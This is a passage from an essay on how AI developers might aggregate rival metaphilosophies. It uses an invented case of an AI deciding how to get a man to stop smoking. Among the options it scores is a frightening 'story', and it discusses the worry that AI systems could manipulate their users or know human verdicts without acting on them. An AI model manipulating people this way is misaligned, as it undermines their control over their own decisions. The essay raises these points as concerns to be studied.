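- Story: tell him about the smoker without asking.
- Reminders: work out when he is most likely to smoke, and send him a message just before.

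Most people might accept such a story from a friend but find the reminders creepy. Research might show that the story works by frightening him out of thinking clearly, while the reminders help him carry out a decision he has already made. An engineer might want a concept of manipulation that protects people's control over their own lives, and the reminders would increase his control.

The table gives invented scores for the options, from 0 (no better than saying nothing) to 10 (the best possible). The developer thinks the case-based view is 60 per cent likely to be right and each of the others 20 per cent.

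| | Case-based | Naturalist | Engineering | Plain average | Average weighted by credence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 48 |
| Ask first | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 175 |
| Story | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Reminders | 1 | 10 | 8 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 80 |

If the system weights the methods equally, it sends reminders. If it weights them by the developer's credences, it tells the story. If it uses a bargaining rule, which is based on the product of the scores, it asks first. If the developer wants to keep options open, the system gives him the facts and leaves the rest for later.

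**Equal weights.** In *An Optimality Argument for Equal Weighting*, Feldbacher-Escamilla (2018) says equal weighting is usually justified by indifference: if nobody can tell n people apart by how rationally they formed their opinions, each opinion should get a weight of 1/n. He thinks an argument from optimality can replace this one. The full paper, *An optimality-argument for equal weighting*, treats equal weighting as a case of weighting by past reliability. For example, suppose three forecasters have each lost 20 points in total. Under a convex loss, the average of their predictions has lost at most 20, so following any one of them would not have done better.

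But this argument needs a record showing that the forecasters have done equally well. Metaphilosophies without records may be equally good, or one may always be right and the others always wrong. Equal weights also depend on how the developer counts the methods. If the developer lists the judgements of ordinary people and of philosophers as separate methods, each with the case-based scores, asking first has the highest average, at 6.0, and the average for the reminders falls to 5.0.

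**Weighting by credence** avoids the counting problem, because the two versions of the case-based view would share its 60 per cent. Philosophers have studied this rule mainly for uncertainty about which moral theory is right. It assumes that a 10 from one method matters as much as a 10 from another. If the naturalist scores ran up to 20 instead of 10, asking first would beat the story by 7.2 to 6.4. The developer also needs a way to set the credences. Thinking the matter over and consulting a survey of philosophers would both rely on considered judgements, which a naturalist might not trust.

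**Parliaments and bargains.** Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed dealing with moral uncertainty through an imaginary parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. With simple majority voting, the case-based delegates would have 60 per cent of the seats and always get their way. The delegates therefore negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were its share of the vote. Without a deal, the story would have a 60 per cent chance of winning and the reminders 40 per cent. The case-based delegates would expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1, or 6.4 points, the naturalists 4.0 and the engineers 4.4. Asking first would give them 7, 5 and 5, so all three groups would prefer it.

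A rule devised by the mathematician John Nash leads to the same choice. It multiplies what each side would gain compared with having no agreement, and picks the option with the largest product. Doubling one method's scores would double every product, so the methods don't need a common scale. But the result depends on what the system does if there is no agreement. The products in the table are based on it saying nothing. If it would tell the story instead, the case-based side could not gain from any deal, so the system would tell it. A compromise also isn't especially likely to be right, and none of the three methods ranks asking first as the best option.

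**Keeping options open.** Both averages rank giving the facts last, but after giving them the system can still ask, tell the story or send reminders next week, whereas the man can't unhear the story. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar argument against aiming at a particular vision of the best future. He argued that locking in today's best guesses for ever could build in errors that people can't yet see. The rule of keeping options open assumes that waiting does little harm and that people will know more later. But the smoker may fall ill in the meantime, and if nobody ever finds out what counts as manipulation, the choice will be no easier next week.

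### Mixing theories

The rules in the smoking case combine numbers, but philosophers mostly produce theories. Someone may be equally drawn to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief and the theory that it is whatever makes a person a good informant. She can give each a probability of one half, but there is no theory halfway between them.

She could instead mix the methods by dividing research effort among them. Suppose a developer has 100 AI agents to assign to a question. If n of them use the right method, their chance of finding the answer is n/(n + 20). Agents using a wrong method never find it. The table uses the same credences as before.

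| Agents using each method (case-based, naturalist, engineering) | Chance of finding the answer |
|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 60, 20, 20 | 65% |
| About 33 each | 62% |

The best division is about 54, 23 and 23, which also gives a 65 per cent chance. The exact weights matter much less here than in the smoking case, because the first few agents who try a method add more than the last few. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientific communities can benefit in this way when some members pursue less promising theories.

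However, a developer could find the right answer without knowing it, and may end up with three answers from three teams and no way to choose. The system could then report several verdicts, explaining what most people judge about the stopped clock, what psychologists have learned about such judgements, and which concept of knowledge would best help someone decide whom to ask for the time. A reader could pick the verdict that fits her question. But the developer would still have to decide which views to include, and a list of views doesn't help a system that has to act. A system that can explain three views of manipulation must still decide whether to tell the smoker the story.

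Bentham's Bulldog suggests mixing the views of several systems and relying on what they have in common, which might remove errors peculiar to one system. In the smoking case, the three methods agree that giving the facts, asking first and using the reminders are each better than saying nothing, so relying on what they agree on excludes only the story.

### Selecting systems on questions with answers

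The closest proposal to meta-induction over metaphilosophies comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favour intuitions about cases or about principles, and how they balance simplicity against fit with the data. Developers would test which constitution does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust the systems with that constitution to answer questions where nobody can check the answers.

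Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this plan might fail. Good reasoning about checkable questions may consist mostly of fitting simple theories to data, while in ethics a system may need to start with the right intuitions. One reply is that a superintelligence would probably lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. Another is that if the plan doesn't work, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of having the right answers.

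The second reply resembles Reichenbach's argument and has a similar gap. In a world where success on checkable questions doesn't carry over to ethics, a system with sound moral intuitions and a poor record in physics might succeed where Shulman's plan fails. But Bentham's Bulldog is concerned with assurance, and nobody in that world would have a reason to pick the successful system. So the plan may well offer the best available reason for trust, though it isn't guaranteed to give the best answers.

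Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a ladder of evaluators. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reached the philosophers' own conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. But the best Kantian and the best utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case the ladder would not lead to a single view. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Even rare errors would add up. If each generation had a 5 per cent chance of rewarding the wrong thing, there would be only about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten generations without doing so.

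A more modest hope is that AI systems will first acquire weak philosophical competence, which is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet check, but where clear thinking leads to better predictions. Strong competence also covers questions that don't seem to have empirical answers, such as the nature of morality. Developers have a reason to want weak competence because it is useful for many tasks. They can also select for it by giving systems problems whose answers the developers know but the systems don't, and seeing which kinds of training work best.

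On this view, weak competence will probably arrive before AI systems become far more capable than people, and it may be enough to help people build safer systems. Nobody can easily test in advance whether a new system would do something well-informed people would consider terrible. But this is a question about what would happen, and developers can score predictions about similar questions.

Performance-based selection therefore suits weak competence well. But high-energy physics arguably fits the definition, and a system could excel at it without knowing what people would find terrible. A better test would be whether a system does well in several such fields without training in any of them, since it would then probably have a general skill. That skill might extend to strong competence, but developers could not check this in the same way, and even someone who finds it plausible can reasonably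 worry that the skill won't extend that far.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does not assume that there is one correct way to do philosophy. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI systems will need philosophy because they will have to apply concepts such as honesty in situations no human has faced. There may be no objectively right way to extend these concepts, but people may still care how AI systems do it. He therefore wants the systems to do "human-like philosophy", the sort that people would endorse on reflection. He suspects that teaching it may be more like introducing someone to a culture than like teaching mathematics.

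This possibility adds a fourth column to the table of metaphilosophies, for the case where there is no truth to find but people want more than useful concepts. The case-based method would probably do best there, since it starts from people's own judgements and revises them in ways they accept. The engineering method might replace a concept that people wanted to keep. Adding the column still leaves no overall winner, and it shows that the list of situations is open to dispute.

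Carlsmith's view also changes what a score has to measure. If there is no truth about a question beyond people's verdicts after reflection, those verdicts are what the score should measure, not just a substitute for it. But different people might reach different verdicts, and Carlsmith takes no strong position on whose should count. He also thinks ethics is harder to score than long-range forecasting, where developers can at least score shorter-range forecasts instead.

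Carlsmith also separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to know how people would extend their concepts, and worries more about whether they will act accordingly. A test that asked systems to predict people's verdicts would measure only the capability, so a system that ignored those verdicts could score as well as one that followed them. A developer who selected systems by performance would therefore need records of what they do as well as what they predict. Carlsmith recommends collecting examples of people extending a concept in real situations, studying how systems change their views when they reflect under safe conditions, and developing better ways to inspect their reasoning.

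He doesn't think that systems must get everything right. People make philosophical mistakes all the time and usually recover from them, and we don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives. He would keep options open by first building systems that avoid such behaviour, then using them to help with harder questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space.

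People may not be able to put off the problem of manipulation, because while they work on everything else they will be relying on systems that could manipulate them. A system also can't always ask the person first. The situation may be too complicated to explain, there may be no time, or the answer may depend on how the system phrases the question. The smoker might agree if the system offers "help that works" but refuse if it offers to play on his fears.

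### The danger of apparent competence

Wei Dai doubts that AI systems will become good at philosophy without special effort. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators of the time did badly. Good training examples were scarce for both. But drawing hands is the easier problem, because anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, people understand how hands work, and developers can always take more photographs. In philosophy, it is hard to tell whether a system is improving, nobody has a good explicit account of what philosophers do, and high-quality examples take a long time to produce. Dai therefore thinks philosophy may remain difficult for AI long after image generators can draw hands well.

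He also worries that AI systems could seem to improve at philosophy more than they really have. When he wrote, almost nobody trusted them to do philosophy. Apparent improvement might lead many more people to trust them, and it could be hard to change those people's minds.

Selecting systems by performance could create this impression by chance alone. Suppose a developer tests 100 systems on 100 questions with a perfect answer key, and every system has a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right. If their mistakes are independent, the best system will typically score about 72 per cent. A longer test would remove most of this effect, but not the effect of a biased answer key. Dai asks for clever benchmarks that would encourage progress without being easy to game.

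He thinks only a good explicit understanding of metaphilosophy can minimize the risk, but he also suggests more practical projects. For example, researchers could train one model purely to persuade, then use the resulting changes to make another model rely less on persuasive tricks that aren't valid reasoning.

One reader objected that philosophers from different traditions disagree about what philosophy is. A system that wrote like the French philosopher Jacques Derrida would look incompetent to most analytic philosophers, while some of Derrida's admirers would deny that analytic work is philosophy. A developer who selected systems by expert ratings would therefore choose different systems depending on which group did the rating. Dai agreed that this is a hard part of the problem. His partial plan is to work out what both traditions are doing, probably by analytic methods, and then decide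 what to do next. He guesses that if this takes too long, developers will choose the training data by their own taste in philosophy and everyone else will hope for the best. Derrida's admirers might reject a conclusion reached by analytic methods, but the plan would at least give both sides a clearer account of what they disagree about.

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai reports the views of four people he talked to privately. One expected the first advanced AI system to quickly make computer copies of human minds and leave philosophical questions to them. Another had an unpublished idea for making AI systems philosophically competent and was fairly sure it would work. The third planned to keep the problem in mind while working on other things, and the fourth thought it was important and neglected but was better suited to different work. Dai concluded that humanity was far from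 having the problem under control.

Dai has also suggested that later pauses would be much easier if people paused AI development and resumed only after learning to build aligned systems that are competent at philosophy and strategy. Someone would have to decide when the systems were competent enough, and pressure to resume might make it hard to reject a high test score as evidence.
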